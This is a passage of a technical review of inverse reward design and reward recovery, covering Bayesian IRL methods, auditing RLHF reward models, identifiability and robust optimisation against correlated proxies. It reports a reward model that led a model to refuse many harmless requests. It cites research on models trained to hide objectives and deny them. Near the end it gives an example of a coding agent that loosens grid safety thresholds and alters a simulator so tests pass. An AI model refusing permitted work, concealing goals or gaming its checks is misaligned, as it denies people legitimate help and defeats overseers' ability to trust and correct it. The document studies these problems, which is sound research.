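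Suppose the robot has watched many people with preferences a, who take path A 88.1% of the time, and equally many with preferences c, who take it 50% of the time. The candidate (0.5, −0.5, 0) is halfway between a and c, so both groups get equal weight. If K treats the two paths as completely different, the estimate is the average of the two frequencies, 0.690, whereas the exponential formula gives 0.731. The estimate would improve if the robot had also watched people with preferences between a and c.

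Mandyam and colleagues prove that the estimated likelihood converges to the true one as the number of training examples grows, if the training rewards cover the space of possible rewards. When the number of demonstrations of the new task also grows, the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true one. They describe this as the first such guarantee for a Bayesian IRL algorithm. The guarantee doesn't include a rate of concentration.

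The coverage requirement is demanding. Mandyam and colleagues use Gaussian kernels, and a short calculation shows that their estimate then depends on w only through the products w·(w_j − w_1). With J different training rewards, the robot can therefore learn about at most J − 1 directions in the space of weights. In one of their experiments, a two-by-two grid has a separate reward for each of its four cells, but only two training rewards are used. The estimate then depends on a candidate w only through the difference between its rewards for two of the cells. The paper reports a posterior concentrated near the true reward, so something other than this likelihood, perhaps the prior, must have contributed.

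The main result comes from a simulated sepsis treatment task in which each state has 46 measurements. A neural network compressed each state and treatment into three features. Mandyam and colleagues used four training rewards, just enough for three weights, and measured the regret of acting on rewards drawn from the posterior. In four versions of the task with different true weights, KD-BIRL's regret was lower than or comparable to that of the other methods with fewer than 1,000 demonstrated decisions.

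The main comparison was with AVRIL, a 2021 method that fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. KD-BIRL had an advantage because it also learned from the four training tasks. When the researchers gave AVRIL a prior based on those tasks, its results varied widely, but that prior contained only the mean and variance of the training rewards. The comparison shows that examples with known rewards are useful when demonstrations are scarce. It is weaker evidence that kernels are the best way to use them, particularly since KD-BIRL scales poorly with the number of weights. In a five-by-five grid with 25 separate rewards, it found the goal but got the rewards of some other cells wrong.

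The same approach could replace the assumed model of how designers write rewards. The experiments in which participants wrote proxies for a hidden true reward produced the paired data this approach needs.

### Working with the values of actions

Many Bayesian IRL methods avoid the integral over trajectories by scoring the human's actions one at a time:

P(action α in state s | w) = exp(β Q(s, α)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, α′)).

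Here Q(s, α) is the agent's expected total reward if it takes action α in state s and then behaves optimally. The normalising constant is a sum over the available actions. A robot in a gridworld may have only four, so the constant is easy to compute once the Q-values are known, but finding the Q-values for new weights takes planning. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), which lets demonstrators have different weights, does 100 rounds of value updates for every set of weights it evaluates. On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, that would be 40,000 individual updates.

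One can reduce this cost by reversing the order of the calculation. Going from a reward to its Q-values takes many rounds of updates, but going from Q-values to the reward takes only one step:

reward(s, α) = Q(s, α) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state),

where γ is the discount applied to future rewards. ValueWalk, a sampling method from 2024, therefore explores possible Q-values and converts them into rewards. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it for environments with a different random reward in every state. The researchers also tried AVRIL, but found its estimates of uncertainty too unreliable for choosing what to ask next.

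*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the idea of starting from Q-values but replaces sampling with optimisation, which scales better. A neural network gives a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and also estimates how the Q-values vary together. The likelihood then has to average the formula for actions over all the Q-values the network considers possible. That average has no exact formula, so the method uses an approximation in which uncertainty weakens the preference between actions. For two actions whose Q-values differ by d on average, with variance v in the difference, the probability of the better one is approximately

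1 / (1 + exp(−βd / √(1 + 3β²v/π²))).

If d = 2, β = 1 and there is no uncertainty, this is 0.881, the same as for path A under preferences a. With a variance of 4, it falls to 0.793.

The researchers tested the posterior in 100 random eight-by-eight gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. If a method is well calibrated, its 90% intervals should contain the true reward 90% of the time. The new method's intervals did so 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk and 52.1% for AVRIL. AVRIL's low coverage also weakens the evidence for KD-BIRL, since AVRIL was the main method it was compared with in the sepsis task.

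When policies were based on the posterior's average reward, the new method's were nearly as good as ValueWalk's. They scored 70.8 and ValueWalk's scored 75.4, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100. The gap was wider for cautious planning. For each method, the researchers chose a policy to do well in the worst tenth of that method's posterior, then judged it by the worst tenth of the reference posterior. The new method scored 49.7 and ValueWalk 62.1. The approximation is therefore less accurate about extreme possibilities than about the average, which matters for a robot that relies on its posterior to avoid unfamiliar dangers.

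The new method's advantage is scale. It learned two Atari games from screen pixels, which the researchers say no Bayesian IRL method had done before. From 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that gives no posterior. The results show that the method can learn to play well from pixels, but they don't show that its uncertainty about the rewards is accurate, because there was no reference posterior for these games.

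In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), each reward corresponds to a goal. The normalising constant for each goal is difficult to estimate, so the method skips the likelihood and fits a model that predicts the probability of each goal directly from a trajectory.

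## Recovering a reward from a language model's outputs

So far the demonstrations have come from people, or from programs standing in for them. IRL can also treat the text that a language model writes as demonstrations and look for a reward that would explain it. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. An auditor who can't see the reward model may still want to know what it rewarded.

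Text is harder to work with than paths on a grid. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token continuations, too many to list or sum over. Text also has no ready-made features like dirt and grass, so researchers use the numbers that a language model computes internally when it processes a text. Few of these numbers have an obvious meaning.

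IRL on a language model also has a different target from IRD. A reward model is a proxy for what people want, so it corresponds to w̃, not w*. IRL tries to recover this proxy, which IRD takes as given, so even a perfect recovery would still leave w* to be inferred. The trained model may also reflect the proxy only partly. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a way to plant biases in training feedback and test for them afterwards, and reports that a reward model's biases are weaker in the model trained on it with reinforcement learning.

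### Comparing the model with its earlier self

RLHF usually penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point, the baseline model π₀. With this penalty, the best possible trained model gives answer o to prompt p with probability

π(o | p) = π₀(o | p) exp(β R(p, o)) / Z(p).

β is the inverse of the penalty's strength. It acts like the rationality parameter, since a weaker penalty lets the model favor high-reward answers more strongly. The constant Z(p) sums over every possible answer, and *rePIRL* (2026) approximates it with samples from a model that it trains alongside the reward.

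Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, make the constant cancel instead. Suppose we see two answers to the same prompt, one from each model, without knowing which is which. The probability that o₁ came from the trained model is

exp(β R(p, o₁)) / [exp(β R(p, o₁)) + exp(β R(p, o₂))].

Z(p) and the baseline's probabilities appear in every term, so they cancel. If the baseline is equally likely to give a polite or a rude answer, the reward is 1 for polite and −1 for rude, and β = 1, then the trained model is polite with probability 0.881. When one answer is polite and the other rude, the probability that the polite one came from the trained model is also 0.881.

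The formula holds only if the trained model has reached the optimum and the comparison model is the one training started from. It measures only the change between the two models, so a preference the starting model already had doesn't show up. As in IRD, β can't be separated from the scale of the reward, so a strong reward can't be distinguished from a weak penalty.

An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can compare the rewards of two answers without learning a reward function. The logarithm of π/π₀ is 0.566 for the polite answer and −1.434 for the rude one, and the difference, 2, equals the difference in reward. A separate reward function is still useful when she has only samples or wants to break the reward down into features.

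### A reward with a margin

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used a margin in place of a likelihood. They worked with two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, and trained them to be less toxic using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. The recovered reward is a linear function of the baseline model's internal representation h(o) of a text:

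R̂(o) = w·h(o) + b.

Training adjusts only w and b. For a non-toxic text o⁺ and a toxic text o⁻, let x = R̂(o⁺) − R̂(o⁻). The loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative. Scoring the pair 3 and 1 gives a loss of −2, while scoring it 1 and 3 gives a loss of 4, so a wrong ranking raises the loss twice as much as a correct ranking with the same margin lowers it. Doubling w doubles the loss. Once the ranking is mostly right, larger weights always lower the loss, so an added limit has to determine their size.

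The data were 2,000 online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, half of them toxic, with 500 held out for testing. In principle, the trained model produces the non-toxic texts and the baseline produces the toxic ones. But the main experiment used what the paper calls "perfect demonstrations", and each round of training drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from the 1,500 training comments. From the paper's description, these appear to be the dataset's own labelled sentences. If so, the method learned more from human labels than from the model's behaviour.

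The headline accuracies are 84.15% for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model, but an appendix gives lower overall accuracies of 74.6% and 84.6%. There, the 70M reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic test comments but only 50% of the toxic ones, while the 410M reward correctly classified 74.0% and 95.2%. The choice of cut-off may explain why the appendix figures differ from the headline ones. The loss contains only differences between scores, so b cancels and the loss does not determine the score below which a text counts as toxic.

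Accuracy against human labels is a poor measure of recovery. The 410M reward and the true reward model agreed on 72% of the test comments. The appendix figures imply that each classified about 84% of comments correctly, and two classifiers with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 73%. So there is little sign that the recovered reward reproduced the true reward model's particular mistakes, which an auditor would most want to find.

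The rewards also respond differently to small edits to the text. Removing an insult from one comment raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13 and the 410M reward from −8.74 to −2.27, but the 70M reward hardly moved (1.37 to 1.39). Paraphrasing a polite notice about deleting an article barely changed the true reward but reduced both recovered rewards by more than half.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train the baseline models again. The table gives the resulting toxicity probability on a set of risky prompts. In the last row, the reward came from an RLHF run that had hardly changed the model's toxicity.

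| Training | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward recovered from poor RLHF | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The 70M result is more informative because the original training reduced the 410M model's toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, which left little change in behaviour to reproduce.

Training for 60 epochs produced 60 versions of the reward. Among those that classified comments well, some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength, because a practitioner can choose the version that suits her or combine several. But the versions are snapshots of one training run and have no probabilities attached, so she can't tell which one most likely explains the model's behaviour.

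### A posterior over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compute a posterior instead. They studied seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. For each prompt in a collection designed to provoke toxic text, the baseline and a detoxified version each wrote about 20 tokens. The features φ(o) are the averages of the model's internal states over the text, and the reward is w·φ(o). With a Gaussian prior on the weights, each pair contributes the likelihood

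1 / (1 + exp(−β w·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])),

where o⁺ is the detoxified model's text. Bou and colleagues interpret this as the probability that an expert prefers o⁺. It is also the formula for telling two models apart, with a linear reward, so it needs no further approximation of Z(p) if RLHF reached its optimum.

The posterior has no simple form, so they fit the closest Gaussian in which all the weights are independent. They then measured how often the average reward ranked the detoxified text above the baseline's text, and how well it separated toxic from non-toxic texts. The second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random non-toxic text scores higher than a random toxic one. They repeated the test with a reward model for helpfulness.

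| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| AUROC | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

A pairwise accuracy of 75% may be better than it looks. In the example with polite and rude answers, half the pairs contain two answers of the same kind, and the baseline's answer is the more polite one in another 6%. So even the true reward would pick out the trained model only 69% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Bou and colleagues don't report how well the true reward does on their pairs, which would show how much room for improvement remains.

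They also describe the predictions as well calibrated, but the reported accuracy and Brier score are not quite consistent. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Each wrong prediction adds at least 0.25 before averaging, so an accuracy of 0.752 implies a score of at least 0.062, but the paper reports 0.053. The two numbers must describe different predictions, perhaps because the researchers rescaled the probabilities before measuring calibration.

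### Measuring the remaining ambiguity

The last row of the table gives the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. When the weights are independent, this is the sum of the logarithms of their variances. It falls as the posterior shrinks, so Bou and colleagues use it to measure how many rewards remain plausible. They divided the data into five rounds, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next, and the log-determinant fell in every round. For the 1B model it ended at −897, compared with −196 for a single round, but pairwise accuracy was about the same (0.752 and 0.760).

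The change is smaller for any one weight. If the features are the model's full internal states, the 1B model has 2,048 features, and the typical standard deviation of a weight falls from about 0.95 to 0.80. The 8B model has 4,096 features, so its lower total of −1,285 corresponds to a typical standard deviation of 0.85. By this measure, the 8B model's weights are slightly less certain than the 1B model's, although Bou and colleagues conclude that larger models make the reward more identifiable.

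Splitting the data into rounds shouldn't matter in itself, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives in five batches or all at once. So either the single-round model saw less data, or the difference comes from the approximation, which had five times as many optimisation steps in the sequential version.

A more serious problem is that the approximate posterior can narrow when the evidence doesn't justify it. Suppose two features always rise and fall together in the data, so the pairs determine the sum of their weights but give no information about the difference. Each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1. After enough data, a Gaussian with independent weights may give each one a standard deviation of 0.10. The correct value is 0.71, because the difference is as uncertain as it was at the start. With more data, the approximate value goes to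 zero while the correct one stays the same. Internal features of language models are often correlated, so a falling log-determinant shows that the approximate posterior has narrowed, but not that the data have ruled out other weights.

As a second check, Bou and colleagues compared the variance of the predicted reward with a text's distance from the training data. The correlation was 0.989, which they take as a sign that the method recognises unfamiliar inputs. Much of this correlation follows from the formula. When the weights are independent and about equally uncertain, the variance of w·φ(o) is roughly proportional to the squared length of φ(o). If the features are standardised, that squared length is the squared distance from the average training text. The variance still distinguished texts with irrelevant inserted keywords from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with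 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. But the comparison didn't include a plain measure of distance, which might have done as well.

### Training a new model on the recovered reward

When Bou and colleagues trained the 1B baseline on the reward from the first round, the model stopped writing toxic text and wrote fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward did.

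The fragments are like the lava in Lavaland. The two models' ordinary outputs rarely contain such text, so the pairs provide little evidence about its reward. Retraining is a harder test than classification because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, including text unlike anything in the data. The retraining used only the posterior's average weights. A natural alternative would be to plan cautiously, as the robots in Lavaland did.

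Beigi and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale in 2026. They trained Llama-2-7B with five reward models and tried to recover each one with a network of 98 million parameters. For each of 50,000 prompts, they used comparisons between one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but only one of the five correlations reached it. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise judgements. These results are better evidence of recovery than accuracy on human labels, because they compare the recovered reward with the reward model itself.

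With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained on the recovered rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original models. In a comparison of methods, the average true reward was 2.15 for the baseline, 4.55 for the original trained model and 4.41 for the model trained on the recovered reward. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the same kind of pairs without a separate reward network, reached 4.52. Closely copying the original model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a recovered reward matches the original reward, since this method produced a closer copy without one.

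### Looking for a known flaw

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether a recovered reward can expose reward hacking. In one case the reward model favoured long answers, and in another it favoured refusals so strongly that the trained model refused 23.4% of harmless requests. They split the recovered reward into a sum of contributions from individual features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal state as a small number of active features. They flagged the features that contributed an unusually large amount to the reward of answers already known to exploit the flaw.

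This produced 22 features for the length flaw, including wordiness, repetition and needless caveats, and 19 for excessive refusal. The flagged part of the reward detected bad answers with an AUROC of 0.88 for length and 0.86 for refusals, compared with 0.79 and 0.63 for simple rules designed for each flaw. Retraining the model with a penalty on the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

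The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the flaw. The recovered reward can show that an answer scored well because it was long, but someone has to say that length was not meant to be rewarded. In IRD terms, the examples provide information about the true weights w* that the model's outputs can't.

### When nobody knows the target

Toxicity is a convenient test because the researchers chose the reward and knew which prompts would elicit toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues advise auditors of an unfamiliar model to choose prompts that capture the property of interest, but auditors can do this only if they already suspect what that property is. If training had also rewarded flattery of one company, auditors could not detect this from prompts that never led either model to mention the company.

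The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective and to deny it when asked. None of these three recovery studies used such a model. An auditor would have to choose the prompts and features without knowing the objective, and couldn't check the answer against the true reward until the end.

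## What must hold for the true reward to be recoverable

IRD can recover the reward a designer intended only if certain assumptions hold about the designer, the environment she had in mind and the reward itself.

### The candidates and the prior

The true reward, or a close approximation, has to be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a Lavaland robot that sees terrain as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of those three values is unlikely to match what the designer wants from every terrain.

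Features like these can also make the robot certain of something false. Suppose dirt has the colour values (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), lava has (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), and clay is exactly halfway between them at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Every linear reward then values clay halfway between dirt and lava. If training contains only dirt and clay, and the robot learns that Alice values them equally, it has to conclude that lava is worth the same. Cautious planning can't help, because all the sampled weights give lava the same value as dirt. In Mindermann and colleagues' tests, the inference that wrongly assumed linear preferences was similarly confident and wrong.

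The prior must also give the true reward a nonzero probability, because a candidate that starts at zero stays there. One that starts very low may need a lot of evidence. In the two-path world with three options, one proxy can at most triple the odds of any preference over indifference. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, Alice would have to write at least seven independent proxies before her real preference became more probable than indifference. Those extra proxies wouldn't help with features absent from training.

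### The designer's choices

The proxy has to produce behavior in training that scores well under the true reward, at least compared with the alternatives. If Alice wants a = (1, −1, 0) but writes b = (−1, 1, 0) and never checks what the robot does, the robot will assign a probability of 0.562 to b and only 0.123 to a.

The model allows for mistakes like this, but β must be roughly right for it to predict how common they are. Suppose that Alice's β is 1, the robot assumes 5, and only a and b are possible, with equal prior probability. When Alice writes b, the robot puts the probability of a at 0.0005, when the correct figure is 0.18. Overestimating β is usually more dangerous than underestimating it, because a robot that has almost ruled out the true reward is unlikely to ask about it.

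Alice's errors also must not be systematic, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. More proxies correct independent errors but reinforce a consistent one. If Alice has confused the dirt and grass weights, she writes b every time, and the odds of b over a grow from 4.6 after one environment like the two-path world to about 2,030 after five.

### What the robot must know about training

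The robot also needs an accurate record of the training environment. Suppose Alice's options are a, b, c = (0, 0, 0) and the lava-averse d = (1, −1, −10), and she writes a. Training had only the dirt path and the grass path, so her choice is equally likely whether her true weights are a or d. But suppose the record wrongly includes a third path, over lava. A designer who hated lava would have written d to keep the robot off that path, so the robot treats Alice's oversight as evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Her choice of a becomes five times as likely if her true weights are a as if they are d (at β = 1).

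The opposite error makes the robot too cautious. If Alice did test her robot near lava and was happy for it to drive through, a record that omits the lava loses that information.

A log of test runs may not be enough to avoid these errors, because the training environment is formally defined as the one in which the designer believes the robot will operate. She may have thought carefully about situations she never tested, or ignored part of a map that she did test.

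The agent model raises the same difficulty, because it describes how the designer expects the robot to behave. Suppose Alice believes that her robot looks only one step ahead. The target is just beyond some grass, so to lead the robot towards it, she gives a reward of 1 for each step on grass and 5 for reaching the target. She expects the robot to take one step on grass and then move to the target. If the inference instead assumes that she expected a robot that plans ten steps ahead, the predicted robot will spend nine steps on grass before finishing, and the inference will treat those nine steps as something Alice wanted.

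### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if all these assumptions hold, several rewards may explain the evidence equally well. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) calls the true reward partially identifiable when this happens. Intuitively, people can do the same thing for different reasons. The thesis is about inferring rewards from behaviour, but IRD has the same problem because it evaluates a proxy only by the behaviour it produces.

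How much this matters depends on the purpose. Any reward that reproduces a demonstrator's behaviour is enough to copy her, as Skalse points out. But a robot that has to act on her intentions in a new environment needs to know what they are, and a reward that reproduces her behaviour may not reveal them.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number preserves the ranking of trajectories in every environment, so the best behaviour stays the same. This change matters only when the prior sets some weights, such as the one for lava, separately.

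The other is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. What the robot gains on entering a state, it loses on leaving. Over an endless run with γ below one, the additions sum to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the robot does. Without discounting, they sum to Φ of the last state minus Φ of the first, so they can't affect the choice between routes that start and finish in the same places.

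Suppose the target in training is six cells to the east, and Alice gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step east and subtracts 1 for each step west. Every route to the target then earns a total of 6 from these rewards, however long it is, so nobody watching the robot could tell whether Alice cares about going east.

The difference may show up in a new map. If one target is three cells to the west and another is six cells to the east, the bonus favours the eastern one by nine points. A change in how actions work can also reveal the difference. In training, every attempt to move succeeded, so a bonus for moving east was identical to a bonus for trying to move east. If the new map has a wall to the east, the robot earns nothing for pushing against it under the first bonus, but under the second it can earn a point per step for ever.

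The size of Ratner and colleagues' feasible reward set measures the range of alternative rewards that one environment leaves possible. But the harm these alternatives do also depends on which differences between the remaining rewards matter in a new environment, so the size of the set alone doesn't determine it.

### When the model of the human is wrong

Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires a model of how people act on their preferences. Most IRL algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality, and Skalse notes that real human data differ observably from data generated this way. Psychology and machine learning can improve the models, but Skalse argues that no realistic model will be free of error. It therefore matters whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward.

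Skalse's thesis gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong. Because the conditions apply to the models themselves, they cover every algorithm that uses those models. One of the papers behind the thesis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), concludes that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward.

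Wrongly assuming that a person doesn't discount the future can be much worse than using the wrong β. Suppose Alice can have X now or Y in five steps, and that she values X at 1 and Y at 1.5. She discounts the future by 10% per step, so Y is worth only 0.89 to her now and she tends to take X. An observer who sees enough of her choices can work out both present values. If the observer uses the wrong β, both estimates are off by the same factor, which doesn't change their ranking. But an observer who assumes that Alice doesn't discount will take 0.89 as her value for Y itself. When X and Y are both available immediately, a robot using this estimate will give her X, although she would prefer Y.

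Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small, adversarially constructed biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

The two-path world shows how both can be true. If someone takes the grass path once in a thousand trips, maximum-entropy IRL with β = 1 infers a gap of 6.9 between dirt and grass. If she takes it once in a million trips, the gap is 13.8, although her behaviour has changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if she takes grass on 12% of her trips, a change of that size moves the estimate by only about 0.01. Errors about very rare actions therefore matter most, and a model of human mistakes is likely to be least reliable for those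 actions.

### Preferences or irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) raise a deeper objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Someone's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she goes about getting it, but observers see only the behaviour. If they don't know how rational she is, they can explain the same behaviour with different preferences by changing their assumptions about her rationality.

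Suppose an agent takes the dirt path on 88.1% of trips. It may prefer dirt and choose fairly sensibly, with weights a and β = 1. It may prefer grass and tend to choose what it likes least, with weights b and β = −1. Or it may have no preference and take the dirt path 88.1% of the time out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in this world, so observing more trips here cannot show which one is right.

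Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the odd ones. An explanation in which the agent wants exactly what it does, or exactly the opposite, is about as simple as any explanation can be. The reasonable account, in which a person has preferences and ordinary human failings, is more complicated.

The same ambiguity applies to written rewards. A designer who wants b and has β = −1 writes a with probability 0.593, the same probability as a designer who wants a and has β = 1. IRD excludes the first designer by assumption.

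This assumption is arguably mild. People make it about one another all the time, and it has independent support in Alice's case, because designers usually watch their robots and change rewards that work badly. The claim that β is positive is much easier to defend than any particular value of β. But this defense deals only with the extreme cases, and doesn't help to distinguish someone who values rest from someone who keeps putting off her work.

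Another reply is to study people whose goals the researchers already know, as in Ratner and colleagues' experiments. Researchers who learn a model of human error this way must still assume that people make similar mistakes when they pursue their own goals. That is plausible, but behaviour alone can't confirm it.

### Assuming a correlation instead

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) assumes only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated on the behaviour of a known reference policy, such as an existing controller, so it doesn't need a model of the designer.

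The reference policy's occupancy of a state-action pair is the discounted share of time it spends there. Weighting each pair by its occupancy gives the mean and standard deviation of the proxy and true rewards, and the ordinary correlation r between them. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that r is positive, and define reward hacking as the case in which optimising the proxy produces less true reward than following the reference policy.

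A positive correlation doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't constrain how the proxy and true rewards relate in states the reference policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for departing from the reference policy's occupancies, a method they call occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* goes further by considering every reward that has correlation r with the proxy. The agent chooses the policy π that does best under the worst of them. Scale all rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let P be the average proxy reward under π. The worst-case value is then

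rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here χ² measures how far the occupancies of π are from those of the reference policy. It is the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the two occupancies.

Any reward in the set is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part contributes the rP term in the formula. The adversary controls only the remainder, and uses it to penalise whatever π does more often than the reference policy. The quantity χ² − P² is the part of π's departure from the reference policy that the proxy doesn't account for.

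For example, Lavaland's cautious planner had to choose between two four-step routes. One has three steps on dirt and one on lava, and the other has two on dirt and two on grass. Alice's proxy is a. Suppose r = 0.8 and the reference policy divides the rest of its time equally between dirt and grass.

| Reference policy's time on lava | Through the lava, worst case | Round it, worst case |
|---|---|---|
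| 10% | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| 1% | −0.84 | −0.06 |
| none | unlimited loss | 0 |

The robot drives through the lava if the reference policy visited it often, and otherwise goes around it. Like IRD, the method relies on the proxy only in situations covered by some earlier experience. But IRD's prior limits how bad lava is likely to be, whereas the adversary in this method can assign any penalty to a place the reference policy never visited.

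If the true reward is in the set, the worst-case value is also a lower bound on how much π improves on the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. A positive value therefore rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

### How well the robust method works

The researchers tested the method, which they call max-min, in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control, a tomato-watering gridworld, and a language model. In the language model environment, a 70-million-parameter model provided the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model provided the true reward. The table gives their results on a scale where the reference policy scores zero.

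| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min optimises the worst case, and its worst case was better than ORPO's in all five environments. It earned less true reward than ORPO in three of them, but it beat the reference policy in every environment, whereas ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic task.

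The worst-case figures are less reassuring than the comparison suggests. A policy that copied the reference exactly would score zero, so the best possible worst case can't be negative, yet every figure in the last column is negative. Training therefore didn't find the best policy by its own standard. The lower bound also guarantees no improvement in any of these environments, so the theory doesn't explain the real improvements that occurred.

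A second version of the method considers only rewards that are linear in known features, with no negative weights. Under the worst such reward, its policies scored 0.20 in traffic control and 0.65 in pandemic control, so they are guaranteed to score at least this well if the true reward has this form. But the proxies each left out a feature of the true reward, commuting time in traffic control and political cost in pandemic control. When the researchers evaluated the policies with the true reward's features, the worst-case scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. So the linear version, like IRD, depends on the true reward being among the candidates.

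This version also produces the weights of the worst reward, which can show a designer where a policy is vulnerable. For its pandemic policy, the worst reward put most of its weight on political cost. These weights aren't an estimate of what the designer wants, and they can include political cost only if somebody has listed it as a feature.

### Choosing r, and what it leaves out

The method replaces β with r, which is also hard to know. In the traffic task, the reference policy's true reward was −1,004 before rescaling. The researchers tried nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, and max-min beat the reference only at 0.3 and 0.4. It scored −1,313 at 0.2 and −1,337 at 0.9.

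Choosing the r whose policy had the best worst-case return requires no knowledge of the true reward, and it worked in the traffic task. But each value of r defines a different set of rewards, so the worst cases being compared weren't measured on the same scale.

They also suggest estimating r from a sample of states and actions that someone has labeled with the true reward. This could take many labels. With 100 independent labels and a sample correlation of 0.4, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.55. In the traffic task, that range includes both values that succeeded and at least one that failed.

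Because the method does not infer weights, it avoids much of what makes IRD difficult. It does not need β, a list of proxies that the designer might have written, or a normalising constant over them. But it also produces no posterior that a robot could refine by asking questions or combine with a second proxy.

The correlation can also undervalue a good proxy. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching a target and 0 otherwise, while the proxy gives 1 for each step towards the target and −1 for each step away. Optimising this proxy leads straight to the target. But if the reference policy moves closer and farther equally often and reaches the target on 1% of its steps, the correlation is only 0.10, because it compares rewards one step at a time and most steps towards the target get no true reward. IRD would give the proxy full credit because it evaluates a proxy by the behaviour it produces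 in training.

### How much information a proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how much information a proxy must convey before a very capable agent can safely optimise it. It assumes that the proxy is independent of the agent's environment given the true reward, so the designer can't adapt her proxy to opportunities that only the agent will discover.

In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid. The agent's proxy reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when simulated safety tests pass. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could add a penalty for this once she knew about it, but she would also have to anticipate all the other ways the agent could exploit the proxy reward.

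The paper's main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent's average performance is to reach a safety threshold V:

information ≥ (1/p) × [V log(V/q) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − q))].

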